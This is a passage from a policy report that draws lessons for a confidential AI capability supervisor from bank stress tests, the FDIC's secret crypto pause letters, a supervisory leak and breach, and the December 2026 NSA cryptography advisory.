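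- Banks will neglect their own risk management and copy the Federal Reserve's view of risk, which creates a "model monoculture". If that view is wrong, they will all be wrong together.
- The Federal Reserve can't take the details back if disclosure turns out to be a mistake.

Barr calculated that the new models for loan, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 and 2025 tests by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The proposal presented changes to the revenue model as largely offsetting this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the revenue model would rely partly on the industry's own estimates, which banks have reason to inflate. He also complained that the proposal acknowledged gaming would increase but did not estimate its effect on capital.

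The new process delayed updates to banks' capital buffers. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve voted to leave every bank's buffer unchanged until 2027, when it could use models that reflected public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), calling the old buffers outdated. He objected to keeping them whether updated buffers would be higher or lower. In the June test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any test since the 2020 reform, Campbell reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). A mild result would normally lower many buffers, so the freeze probably kept some requirements higher than they would have been.

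The Board adopted the changes on September 30 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028 according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. Banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year instead of one, and the worse result will count. That should make it harder to prepare for one particular shock.

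Barr again cast the only dissenting vote. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, went further. He thinks the stress tests are increasingly hollow and that the Federal Reserve should stop using them to set capital requirements. He would instead use them to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions, which is closer to what the old review of capital plans did.

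The banks got most of what they had sued for. By early December their trade groups had decided to withdraw the lawsuit, according to 中财网's *美联储压力测试透明度提升 银行资本规划空间扩大* (2026).

### Whether publishing the results helps

The fight over the models barely affected the publication of results, but economists disagree about whether results should be published. Goldstein and Sapra (2014), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, accept that investors who know a bank's weaknesses can discipline it, for example by charging it more to borrow, but they describe several drawbacks. Banks may make choices that look good in the test but are bad in the long run. Creditors may overreact to a poor result because each expects the others to pull their money out. And investors who rely on the published results may do less research of their own, so supervisors learn less from market prices.

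Disclosure can also destroy a kind of insurance. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure*, model banks that must raise a certain amount of cash by selling an asset. In an invented example, three banks each need $90 million to survive, and their assets are worth $120 million, $100 million and $50 million. If nobody knows which asset is which, buyers will pay the average, $90 million, and all three banks survive. If the regulator publishes the values, the third bank can raise only $50 million and fails.

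In a crisis the assets might be worth $110 million, $80 million and $20 million. The average is now $70 million, so all three banks fail if the regulator discloses nothing. Full disclosure saves only the first bank. But if the regulator announces only that the first two banks have passed, buyers will pay $95 million, the average of the two, for each bank's assets, and both survive. On this reasoning, a regulator should disclose little in good times and give coarse information in bad times. The agencies released the 2009 results in bad times, as this advice recommends, but they published much more than a pass or a fail. Regulators also publish detailed results of the annual tests in good years, which goes against the advice.

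The evidence from markets is more favorable to disclosure. Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, measured the size of movements in bank share prices around the dates when results came out. They counted movements in either direction, because good news for one bank and bad news for another can cancel out in an average. Prices moved more than usual and trading was heavier, especially for riskier banks and those with more debt, so investors were evidently learning something from the results. The study also found no sign of a decline in private research on banks, one of the harms that Goldstein and Sapra feared. However, these price movements don't show that disclosure made banks behave better.

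*The Disciplining Effect of Supervisory Scrutiny in the EU-Wide Stress Test* (Kok, Müller, Ongena and colleagues, 2023) examines how the test affected banks' risk-taking. In the European test, banks make their own projections using a common scenario and method, and supervisors then challenge those projections. The researchers had confidential data on these exchanges from 2016, including how many there were and how long they lasted. Banks in the test later reduced their credit risk compared with banks outside it, and those questioned more intrusively reduced it more. The researchers found no similar effect from higher capital charges or publicity.

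This suggests that the private argument between bank and supervisor did more good than the published number. The finding isn't conclusive, because the banks in the test were not a random sample and supervisors may have pressed hardest where there was most risk to cut. It also comes from a system in which banks do the first calculation. In the American test, the Federal Reserve does its own calculation, so banks and supervisors have less to argue about.

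### What the method needs

A stress test works only if regulators have already agreed on how to measure bank capital. They adopted an international definition in 1988 and have revised it several times since. Without a shared definition, the Federal Reserve could have told ten banks in its 2009 stress test that they looked weak, but not how much more capital each needed.

A stress test needs data that are defined the same way at every bank. If one bank counts a loan as bad after one missed payment and another waits for three, their projected losses will differ even if their borrowers are identical. Standard forms prevent much of this inconsistency, and examiners can check the forms against each bank's records.

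Finally, a rule has to turn the result into an obligation. In the 2026 test, all 32 banks stayed above their minimum requirements, and the Federal Reserve published the results. No bank's requirement changed, because the Federal Reserve had suspended the link between the test and the buffer. A supervisor of AI developers could likewise collect comparable scores on a hacking test and achieve little unless it had decided in advance which score would require a developer to add safeguards or stop training.

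## When the FDIC privately asked banks to pause crypto activity

In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent confidential letters to 24 banks that dealt in cryptocurrency or planned to, asking them to hold off while it studied the risks. The Federal Reserve's stress test also restrains many banks at once, but it does so publicly. Senator Hagerty's complaint about secrecy concerned the FDIC's treatment of such banks. Under the AI proposal, a supervisor might likewise tell several companies to stop the same activity without publicly explaining why.

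### A request for notice

In 2021 the FDIC planned to tell banks publicly which crypto activities were allowed and what it expected of banks that took them up. The next year it decided to study individual banks' plans first, according to the FDIC inspector general's report *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (2023). It would give each bank feedback on its plans and work with the other agencies on guidance for the whole industry.

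On April 7, 2022, the FDIC asked all the banks it supervised to report any crypto activity they were engaged in or planning. The notice, FIL-16-2022, covered holding crypto for customers, helping them trade it, and keeping the reserves behind stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value. The FDIC said it would review what the banks sent and respond "in a timely manner".

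People disagree about whether banks had to file the reports. In *Testimony of Paul Grewal* (2025), Grewal, the chief legal officer of Coinbase, the largest publicly traded cryptocurrency company in the United States, told a House subcommittee that the FDIC had "formally required" them. But in *Procedures for Reviewing Notifications of Engagement in Crypto-Related Activities* (2022), Eberley and Pearce, who ran the FDIC's supervision and consumer protection divisions, told its regional offices that notification "is not a requirement". They also told staff to follow the same procedures for any bank whose crypto plans they heard about in another way, so a bank that didn't notify the FDIC could still be reviewed.

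By January 2023 the FDIC knew of 96 banks that were interested in crypto or already involved in it.

### What the FDIC asked banks to do

The earliest letter that Grewal cited is dated March 11, 2022, almost four weeks before the notice went out. The FDIC sent the last one in May 2023. The table shows five examples from Grewal's testimony.

| Date | What the bank did or planned | What the FDIC asked |
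|---|---|---|
| April 15, 2022 | Give customers access to Bitcoin and Ethereum through its app | Pause all crypto activity related to the product |
| May 4, 2022 | Let customers buy and sell Bitcoin through its app | Don't launch the product |
| September 9, 2022 | Hold crypto for customers, help them trade it and let them spend Bitcoin | Don't proceed until the FDIC finishes its review |
| October 17, 2022 | Bought crypto and swapped less than $25,000 of it for digital collectibles | Buy no more until the FDIC finishes its review |
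| May 5, 2023 | Open an account to hold the reserves behind another company's stablecoin | Don't proceed with any crypto activity for now |

The FDIC's letter to another bank, dated October 21, 2022, shows how long the process could take. In May 2021, the bank had first described its plan to offer Bitcoin through a mobile app. It briefed the FDIC again in April 2022, sent documents that month and in June, and reported in August that it had started testing. The FDIC sent further questions on October 6 and began an examination on October 11. Ten days later, it asked the bank to "refrain from providing this service" until the review was complete. It promised feedback "as appropriate", gave no date, and told the bank not to disclose the letter.

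In another letter, which Banking Dive quoted, the FDIC asked a bank to wait while the agency decided what to expect of banks engaged in crypto activity. The agency would notify "all FDIC-supervised banks at a later date" of its decision. The pause depended on that decision, so the bank could not end it by managing its risks well.

### The inspector general's findings

Crypto companies had long suspected that regulators were privately discouraging banks from crypto activity. In October 2023, the FDIC's inspector general, who can read confidential supervisory information (CSI), confirmed that the agency had sent banks letters asking them to pause it. The FDIC had set no deadline for reviewing the banks' answers and had not defined when a review would be complete. By August 2023, some banks had still received no feedback.

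Ledger Insights' *FDIC publishes crypto 'pause' letters including USDF consortium* reports that the FDIC failed to respond "in most cases". Outsiders could not tell how many banks were waiting, because the FDIC's senior managers requested redactions that removed the figures from the published version of the inspector general's report.

One bank submitted its plans and asked for approval. The FDIC replied that its procedure did not provide for a "non-objection", a supervisor's statement that it does not object to an activity. It still asked the bank not to proceed until receiving feedback, even though that feedback might never amount to permission. When the inspector general's staff asked what "final supervisory feedback" meant, an FDIC official said it was the final version of the feedback sent to the bank.

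The inspector general also found that the FDIC had listed the risks of crypto but had not assessed how likely or serious they were. Without that assessment, the FDIC had little basis for telling a bank which safeguards would be enough.

The FDIC accepted the criticism and promised to fix the process by January 30, 2024. In February it amended Eberley and Pearce's instructions to cover the timing of feedback and to require examiners to tell a bank when the review was complete. Grewal complained that the FDIC had left the deadlines to its regional offices. A year later, according to Grewal, the inspector general's website still listed the recommendation as unimplemented.

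### The lawsuit over the letters

After the report appeared, Coinbase sought copies of the letters through History Associates, a company that specializes in Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests. The FDIC refused in January 2024 and later rejected an appeal, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase announces lawsuits against SEC, FDIC in Freedom of Information Act dispute*. The FDIC maintained that the letters were CSI, which FOIA's Exemption 8 allows it to withhold, and would not release even redacted copies. History Associates sued on June 27.

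In November, Judge Ana Reyes ordered the FDIC to review 23 letters and release what it could. The copies became public in December, but they were so heavily redacted that they were nearly incomprehensible. After comparing four of them with the originals, Reyes criticized the FDIC's "lack of good-faith effort in making nuanced redactions". She wrote that the agency could not black out "everything that is not an article or preposition". The order appears in the court record that Coinbase has published.

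On January 3, 2025, the FDIC released more readable versions of the earlier letters and two more, bringing the total to 25. It also released Eberley and Pearce's instructions. Later that month, the judge gave the FDIC until February 7 to hand over any other pause letters.

Travis Hill, the FDIC's new acting chairman and a longstanding critic of its approach to crypto, released 175 documents on February 5. In a cover note, the FDIC (2025) counted 64 records of correspondence with the 24 banks and 111 about other institutions. In March the FDIC (2025) told History Associates' lawyers that it had finished searching for pause letters. By then it had released 185 documents totaling 752 pages, all with some redactions.

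In May 2025 the judge ordered the FDIC to search for its remaining policies on answering FOIA requests. On November 19 the judge heard both sides' motions for summary judgment, which asked for a ruling without a trial, but did not rule that day.

### A covert ban or a cautious review

Grewal describes the letters as part of a secret and indiscriminate campaign to keep banks out of crypto. A federal agency that wants to ban an activity normally has to propose a rule, publish its reasons and consider comments, and anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court. In Grewal's account, the FDIC got the effect of a ban without going through this process. Coinbase has a commercial interest in that account, since in February 2025 it was urging the banking agencies to let banks outsource crypto services to companies like itself.

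But Hill reached much the same conclusion after reading the FDIC's own files. In a statement the FDIC published with the documents, he described repeated requests for more information, months of silence, and instructions to pause. Banks met resistance "almost universally", including those that had not received one of the 25 letters. Hill had criticized the policy before he took charge of the agency, so he was not a neutral reader either.

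The FDIC's earlier leaders presented the policy as caution about a risk they didn't yet understand. They had reason to be cautious. The value of crypto assets fell from $3 trillion to $1.2 trillion between November 2021 and April 2023. One crypto company went bankrupt in 2022 after falsely telling customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money. The agency also feared that if people rushed to cash in a stablecoin, the bank holding its reserves would suddenly lose deposits.

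The numbers give this account some support. The FDIC knew of 96 interested banks and sent pause letters to 24, which looks more like selection than a blanket ban. Grewal sees a common "playbook" in the similar letters from different regional offices, but Eberley and Pearce had told those offices to consult headquarters on almost every response so that the FDIC would treat banks consistently. A supervisor acting in good faith would also want that consistency.

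The FDIC's failure to answer is harder to explain as case-by-case review. A supervisor judging each proposal individually should eventually have approved some, rejected others and attached conditions to the rest. Some banks did receive feedback, but others had heard nothing by August 2023, up to 17 months after the first letter, and at least one was waiting for an industry-wide policy. The released documents don't establish that officials intended a ban, but a bank that never got an answer was in much the same position as if they had intended one.

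### Crypto companies' bank accounts

Many crypto companies went further and accused regulators of forcing banks to close their accounts, a practice known as debanking. The letters mostly don't support that accusation. When fuller versions of the letters came out, Banking Dive reported that the FDIC had told banks to pause crypto activity but had not expressly ordered them to stop serving crypto firms. Eberley and Pearce's instructions excluded the ordinary accounts a crypto company uses to run its business.

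The May 2023 letter comes closest to supporting the debanking claim, because it concerned an account for another company. But the account was meant to hold the reserves behind a stablecoin, and the FDIC treated this as a crypto activity of the bank itself. Ledger Insights likewise concluded that, with one important exception, the letters didn't appear to support the claim.

Banks may still have dropped crypto customers because they feared their supervisors. A bank that received a pause letter could reasonably conclude that any connection with crypto was unwelcome. Grewal says that many banks did cut ties, but the letters are about banks' own products, so they can't show how often that happened or why.

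The distinction between a bank's products and its customers also matters for judging the FDIC's honesty. In January 2023 the FDIC and the other federal banking agencies said publicly that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any type of customer. Read literally, this did not contradict the letters, which were mainly about what banks themselves could offer, though Grewal calls it a direct contradiction. In the same statement, the agencies warned that holding certain crypto assets was very likely to be unsafe for a bank. But few readers would have guessed that the FDIC was also asking banks not to help customers buy Bitcoin.

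### Why banks complied

Most banks seem to have complied with the pause while it was secret. Hill said that "the vast majority of banks simply stopped trying", and the inspector general found that some recipients had given up their crypto plans or were no longer under FDIC supervision. Neither published a count of the banks that complied, and the fall in crypto prices probably also deterred some.

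The FDIC worded the letters as requests, but a bank that ignored one would have been defying the agency that rates it. Grewal told Banking Dive that a bank that went ahead could expect what amounted to a government audit, with very little time to respond. Caitlin Long, the head of Custodia Bank and another critic, said the letters worked like cease-and-desist orders. A supervisor with similar power over AI developers could probably get them to pause quickly without a formal order, but it could also keep a bad pause going for a long time.

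### Where the process failed

In the October 2022 letter, the FDIC cited its April notice but no law requiring the bank to wait, and it did not accuse the bank of breaking any rule. To issue a formal order, it would have had to find an unsafe practice or a violation, which the bank could have contested. The request gave the bank no such finding to contest. Any confidential pause needs a stated legal basis, even if only the companies concerned can read it.

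The FDIC also did not tell banks what they had to do to pass its review. Its internal instructions listed subjects to consider, such as computer security, money laundering and whether customers might be confused, but did not define an acceptable result. One standard request list had 26 items, including board minutes, training materials and sales projections. A bank could supply all of them and still not know whether it was any closer to an answer. The FDIC may not have known enough in early 2022 to set firm criteria, but it could have told banks what it was trying to find out and when it expected to decide.

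Because the pause had no end date, the FDIC could delay with little consequence to itself. The delay hurt the banks, which were not allowed to complain publicly about the letters. If the pause had expired after, say, 90 days unless the FDIC renewed it with written reasons, officials would have had to reconsider each case, and they could still have extended the pause where they had real doubts.

The October letter listed officials the bank could call with questions but did not mention an appeal. The bank's business partner, a company in which the bank's parent had invested, had even less recourse. It stood to lose business because of a letter the bank was forbidden to show it. Outsiders couldn't tell whether any bank had challenged a pause or whether any challenge had succeeded.

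The inspector general was the only effective outside check while the letters were secret, and the process was slow. The inspector general's report came 19 months after the first letter, and the public could read heavily redacted copies of the letters only after another 14 months and a lawsuit. The FDIC could have published how many banks it had asked to wait, and for how long, without naming any of them.

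The pauses also gave banks a reason to be less open. The bank in the October case had told the FDIC about its plans 17 months earlier and kept it informed, but the FDIC asked it to stop just as it was testing the product. Other banks with new products might reasonably decide to tell their supervisor as late as possible. An AI developer that expected reporting a capability finding to lead to an open-ended pause would have the same reason to delay its report.

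## What rivals and intruders can still learn

A developer is more likely to report a capability finding if it trusts the supervisor to keep the finding from its rivals. Rules like the Federal Reserve's forbid the supervisor's staff from giving one company's file to another. But rivals can still infer a finding from what the supervisor does, someone who knows it can leak it, or an intruder can steal it from the supervisor's computers.

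### What a requirement gives away

When a supervisor imposes the same requirement on every developer, they all learn that the supervisor is worried about something. How much more a rival learns depends on how often the supervisor would have imposed the requirement anyway.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that some other developer has crossed a hacking threshold. It expects the supervisor to impose a common requirement with probability 90% if another developer has crossed the threshold and 10% if none has, since supervisors sometimes act on a general worry or a false alarm. All of these numbers are invented. In 100 such situations, another developer would have crossed the threshold in 20, and the supervisor would act in 18 of them. It would also act in 8 of the other 80. A rival that sees the requirement is therefore in one of 26 situations, and in 18 of them another developer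 has crossed the threshold. The calculation is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence:

New estimate = (0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

The rival hasn't seen a test result or a name, but it now thinks another developer has probably crossed the threshold. The table applies the same formula to other things the rival might see, again with invented numbers and a starting estimate of 20%.

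| What the rival sees | Probability if another developer has crossed | Probability if none has | Rival's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test on a fixed schedule | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| A common requirement | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| No requirement | 10% | 90% | 3% |
| A common requirement from a supervisor that often acts as a precaution | 90% | 45% | 33% |

A rival learns nothing from a test on a fixed schedule, because the test takes place whatever anyone has found. The largest American banks, for example, learn nothing about one another from having to take a stress test every year. But if the supervisor asks developers for test results only after one of them has reported a finding, the request is a clue. The comparison in the AI proposal would therefore be safer as a regular exercise. Even then, the rival's estimate rises to 69% if the supervisor imposes a requirement because of the results.

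A supervisor can make its actions less revealing by acting more often without a finding, as in the last row of the table. But it would then impose the requirement 45% of the time when nobody had crossed the threshold, and developers would soon resent that. It could instead make some safeguards permanent. If every developer must always keep its test environments off the internet, the supervisor doesn't need to order this after an alarming result, so rivals see no change. This works for precautions that place little burden on developers, but not for a pause in training, which nobody would accept as a permanent rule.

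The content of a requirement can also reveal the finding behind it. An order to isolate test environments suggests a hacking result, while an order to screen questions about viruses suggests a biological one. A vaguer order would reveal less, but vague requests can work badly, as the FDIC's crypto letters showed.

These problems are worse when there are few firms. If an OCC review of 40 banks leads to a new requirement, each bank has 39 others to suspect. If there are only five AI developers, each one that did not report the finding knows that the source, if there is one, is among the other four. If the rival in the example suspects all four equally and assumes that only one has crossed, its 69% is about 17% for each. In practice it won't suspect them equally, because it probably knows who has just finished training a large model.

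Guessing that a competitor holds dangerous bonds usually does little to help a bank run its own business. But a developer that guesses a competitor's model can break into hardened networks learns that the ability is within reach, and perhaps that its own models are behind. It might then put more effort into the same line of research, which the requirement was supposed to prevent.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

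The US government faced this problem after Anthropic and OpenAI separately reported cryptographic weaknesses to it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, was in a similar position to the supervisor in the proposal, although it doesn't supervise AI developers. Competing companies had given the government secret findings, and it now had to make other organizations act on them.

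On December 2 the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The joint statement published by the NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms, and it described no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies endorsed the advice that day, according to Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so the list did not reveal which companies had disclosed the discoveries.

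In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs but withheld their methods, the exact dates and the names of the algorithms. They had also restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on common cryptography.

By then outsiders had worked out a good deal. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) pointed out on the day of the warning that the NSA had referred to "companies" in the plural, which suggested that more than one developer had found something. Constantin reported that the Financial Times named the two companies on December 3, two days before they confirmed it.

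The most revealing document was the NSA's technical advice. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography libraries of the programming language Go, analyzed it the day it came out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026). He noticed that the agency had told operators to look for elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects that many websites and apps use to agree on secret keys and to sign data. The instruction therefore covered the smaller 256-bit curves that much of the internet relies on, but the NSA gave no similar warning about RSA, an older method based on the difficulty of factoring large numbers.

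Valsorda found other clues. The NSA also flagged a specialized kind of cryptography that mostly uses curves of about the same size. It accepted a hybrid of old and new methods that it had advised against, apparently because it was in a hurry and the hybrid was already widely available. It did not mention a breakthrough in quantum computers, which suggested that the attack would run on ordinary ones. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought.

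The Columbia computer scientist Steven Bellovin reached a similar conclusion in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). He took the advice to mean that some elliptic curves were no longer strong enough. Since the NSA still accepted RSA, he also inferred that AI systems had probably made no progress on factoring, which is useful to anyone deciding which problem to attack next.

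These readings may be wrong. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, explains that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an algorithm it leaves out isn't necessarily weak. Matishak and Martin add that the NSA had not approved any of the flagged methods for these government systems. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a government briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that by December 6 neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards.

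Still, the NSA could hardly have hidden everything. Operators can't replace a weak method unless someone tells them which methods to look for, and experts can analyze any list detailed enough to be useful. The same would be true of a technical requirement for AI developers.

### False alarms and falling prices

Secrecy also led people to wrong conclusions. On November 30 Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to several outside cryptographers, who set up a group to assess such discoveries calmly. Knodel (2026) writes in *How to Respond Not if but When* that when the group's website appeared with a promise of a statement, people took it as evidence of a catastrophe. The group found no practical threat to the cryptography in use.

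Two days later the NSA issued its warning about the unpublished findings, and many readers confused the two sets of findings. At first, Matishak and Martin could not tell which research the government meant. The companies did not confirm until December 5 that the findings were unrelated. Johnson says that, lacking information, people speculated in increasingly dire terms, including fears that banks would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

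Investors reacted quickly. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves to sign transactions, fell more than 5.5% within four and a half hours, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*. The next day it fell about 13% and traded as low as $50,926. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) reported that James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to the NSA's call. By December 5 the price was below $41,000, about half its level a month earlier, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

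The warning doesn't explain the whole decline. In *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*, Tangermann (2026) wrote that Bitcoin had already been through "a brutal period". Rumors about AI and encryption had also been spreading since late November. But the official assurance that there was no immediate threat did not stop the selling, and such an assurance is hard to evaluate when nobody can see the evidence behind it.

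An AI supervisor could avoid some of this by sending its requirement privately to a few developers. The NSA had to go public because thousands of organizations needed to change their systems. A private requirement would keep the news from most investors for a while, but the developers that received it could still draw the inferences in the worked example.

### What each company knew about the other

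The cryptography case would be good evidence for the AI proposal if the government had kept Anthropic's finding from OpenAI, and OpenAI's from Anthropic, until both were ready to speak. No outsider has shown that it did. The companies say they made their discoveries separately, "in recent months", but they haven't said when each learned about the other's. Government officials might have told them, or employees might have talked. They could have found out by December 3 at the latest, when the Financial Times named them both.

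They may also have guessed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Reuters' unnamed sources said Anthropic had been holding back since October and Google had nearly stopped in November. The news site The Information reported OpenAI's pause on November 30.

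If the report is right, the NSA came close to imposing a common requirement but worded it as a request, as the FDIC had in its letters to banks. A company that receives such a request has good reason to think that somebody has found something. Google has not announced a finding in this case. If it had none, it probably learned from the request that a competitor had one.

The FDIC's letters remained largely hidden from the public for 19 months, but the press learned of the cryptography pause within about two months of its earliest reported start. AI researchers would notice if their employer suddenly stopped an entire line of work, and many have friends at other companies.

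### People who talk

In the cryptography case, information came from a private source as well as from inference. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the 256-bit curves, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than other people do. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understood that the people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. Some of what others said publicly may have come from such people or may have been guesswork, and readers had no way to tell which.

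One well-documented leak from bank supervision involved Rohit Bansal, who was an examiner at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York before he joined Goldman Sachs in 2014 to advise banks. Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the New York Fed, passed him confidential supervisory documents. Some concerned a Goldman client that Bansal had helped to supervise. Bansal shared material with colleagues at Goldman. The firm discovered the leak that autumn, reported it and fired him.

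New York's Department of Financial Services fined Goldman $50 million in October 2015. Goldman also agreed to take no new consulting work for three years if the work would require the department's permission to see confidential information. In August 2016 the Federal Reserve fined Goldman another $36.3 million, finding that the bank's staff had been using confidential supervisory information in presentations to win clients since at least 2012. Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to stealing government property, a misdemeanor in this case, and received probation.

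The two fines came to about one day's revenue for Goldman. The individuals suffered more, with criminal records and lost careers, which may deter other examiners. But a similar prosecution could be harder today because the Justice Department now takes a narrower view of what counts as government property.

The temptation would be stronger in AI. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, so a supervisor would have to recruit from the developers and would often lose staff back to them. Bansal needed documents because the details of a bank's condition fill many pages. A former AI examiner could tell a new employer something valuable in one sentence, such as which training method suddenly improved a rival's hacking score. Investigators can trace a document through emails and downloads, but they would have much more trouble proving that someone used a remembered idea.

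A supervisor could make examiners wait before joining a developer and limit each finding to the few people who need it. It would also have to be careful about what it tells outside experts. The OCC's briefing of a consultant after its sales-practices review showed that even an anonymous summary can give an advantage to whoever hears it first. The NSA is considering a stricter approach for cryptography, which would require people in the AI industry who do sensitive code-breaking work to have government security clearances, according to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, and Faisal. Background checks would screen out some risky people, but Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied the NSA's secrets in 2013.

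### The break-in at the OCC

Outsiders can also steal a bank's secrets by breaking into its regulator's systems. In February 2025, the OCC discovered that intruders had got into its email through an administrator's account. That April, it told Congress that they had reached highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks it supervised. Bloomberg reported that they had been able to read about 150,000 messages from around 100 officials' accounts, going back to mid-2023.

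A supervisor is an attractive target because it keeps information from many companies in one place. An intruder who wants to know the weaknesses of ten banks could break into the agency that examines them instead of breaking into all ten, so even a bank with excellent security could lose its secrets through the agency's email.

The breach also reportedly led JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon to send the OCC less information electronically. Prescott's argument about candor concerns what supervisors choose to publish, but a bank that expects its supervisor to be hacked has a similar reason to withhold information.

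In July 2026 the three federal banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC) responded with new procedures. Their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach* covers "highly sensitive information", such as network diagrams, detailed results of simulated break-ins, technical descriptions of security weaknesses, and plans for replacing senior managers. Banks tell examiners which of the requested documents they think belong in this category. Examiners discuss the request with the bank and then decide whether to treat the material differently.

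If they agree, they can read it at the bank's offices or on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted version or a summary. They can still take a copy for their records if they need one and their superiors approve. The agencies also promised to tell banks within 72 hours about a material compromise of confidential supervisory information. The ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) reported that the American Bankers Association welcomed the change, especially the prospect of keeping more information on banks' own systems.

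The clock on the 72-hour promise starts only once the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has worked out which banks it affects. The promise is also subject to "applicable legal considerations", and the statement gives banks no rights enforceable in court. At the OCC, intruders apparently read email for well over a year before anyone noticed, and a deadline that starts after discovery would not have shortened that period.

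SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms and banks, goes further in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026). It recommends that examiners view most sensitive material on systems the company controls, which can record each viewing and block downloads, and that some material be shared only in conversation. It argues that companies should not share their most sensitive security data at all, including the results of simulated attacks. Withholding this data would prevent its theft from the agency, but examiners also need such evidence to judge whether a bank is secure.

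### Protecting capability findings

Having examiners read material on the developer's premises suits capability findings well. The developer already has to protect its models, test transcripts and any working attacks they contain, and a second copy at the supervisor would give thieves another target. Examiners can watch a model break into a test network without keeping a copy of the attack code. On-site review helps only if the developer's own security is good, so the supervisor would have to check that too.

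A supervisor could compare developers using summaries. To decide whether five models are near the same threshold, it might need only each model's score, the version and date of the test, how much human help the model had, and the safeguards in place. Anyone who stole that file would learn which developer was ahead but not how to carry out the attack. For the results to be comparable, every company would have to measure the same thing, as in bank stress tests.

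Letting companies flag their own sensitive material also makes sense, since a developer's engineers will often know which details would most help an attacker. But a developer could flag an embarrassing test as dangerous just to keep it out of the supervisor's files. The banking agencies' arrangement limits this by leaving the decision to examiners.

It would be a mistake to rely on conversation for the most important findings. OCC examiners accepted Wells Fargo's explanations of its sales practices for years, and written evidence later helped the inspector general establish what the examiners had missed. A supervisor could leave the full test record with the developer but keep a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match the record if anyone altered it. Investigators could later check that the developer had kept the original.

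Having examiners read files only on a developer's own systems helps protect against theft, but if those systems log each viewing, the developer can see what interests the examiners. If examiners ignore its cryptography tests for months and then suddenly read all of them, the developer may reasonably suspect that a rival has reported something. Examiners could avoid this by reviewing the same set of files at every developer on a fixed schedule, including files they don't currently need.

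A 72-hour notice would be too slow for some capability findings. A bank can change its network if its network diagrams are stolen, but a usable attack on common software may cause harm within hours. The supervisor should probably warn the developer as soon as it suspects a theft, and also tell the people who can fix the software. Some weaknesses can't be fixed quickly even with early warning. Anthropic and OpenAI have known about the cryptographic weaknesses longer than almost anyone, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to safer methods until the first half of 2027.

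## How governments already collect findings from AI developers

American and European governments already receive a good deal of private information from AI developers, though they watch them less closely than the Federal Reserve watches banks. The U.S. federal government tests models under voluntary agreements. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents and evaluate models. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests models that developers make available to it.

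The table compares these arrangements with bank supervision as of December 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | Can the government compel access? | Must it keep findings confidential? | Must the company? | Does it compare companies? | Can it force changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank supervision | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US federal AI framework | No | Yes, on agreed terms | No known general duty | The plan includes a classified test of hacking ability | Not under the framework, but it has used export controls |
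| California | Written reports only | It can withhold them from the public | No | Anonymous yearly summary of incidents | Only fines for breaking the reporting law |
| New York | Written reports only | It can at least withhold trade secrets | No | Yearly report | Only fines for breaking the reporting law |
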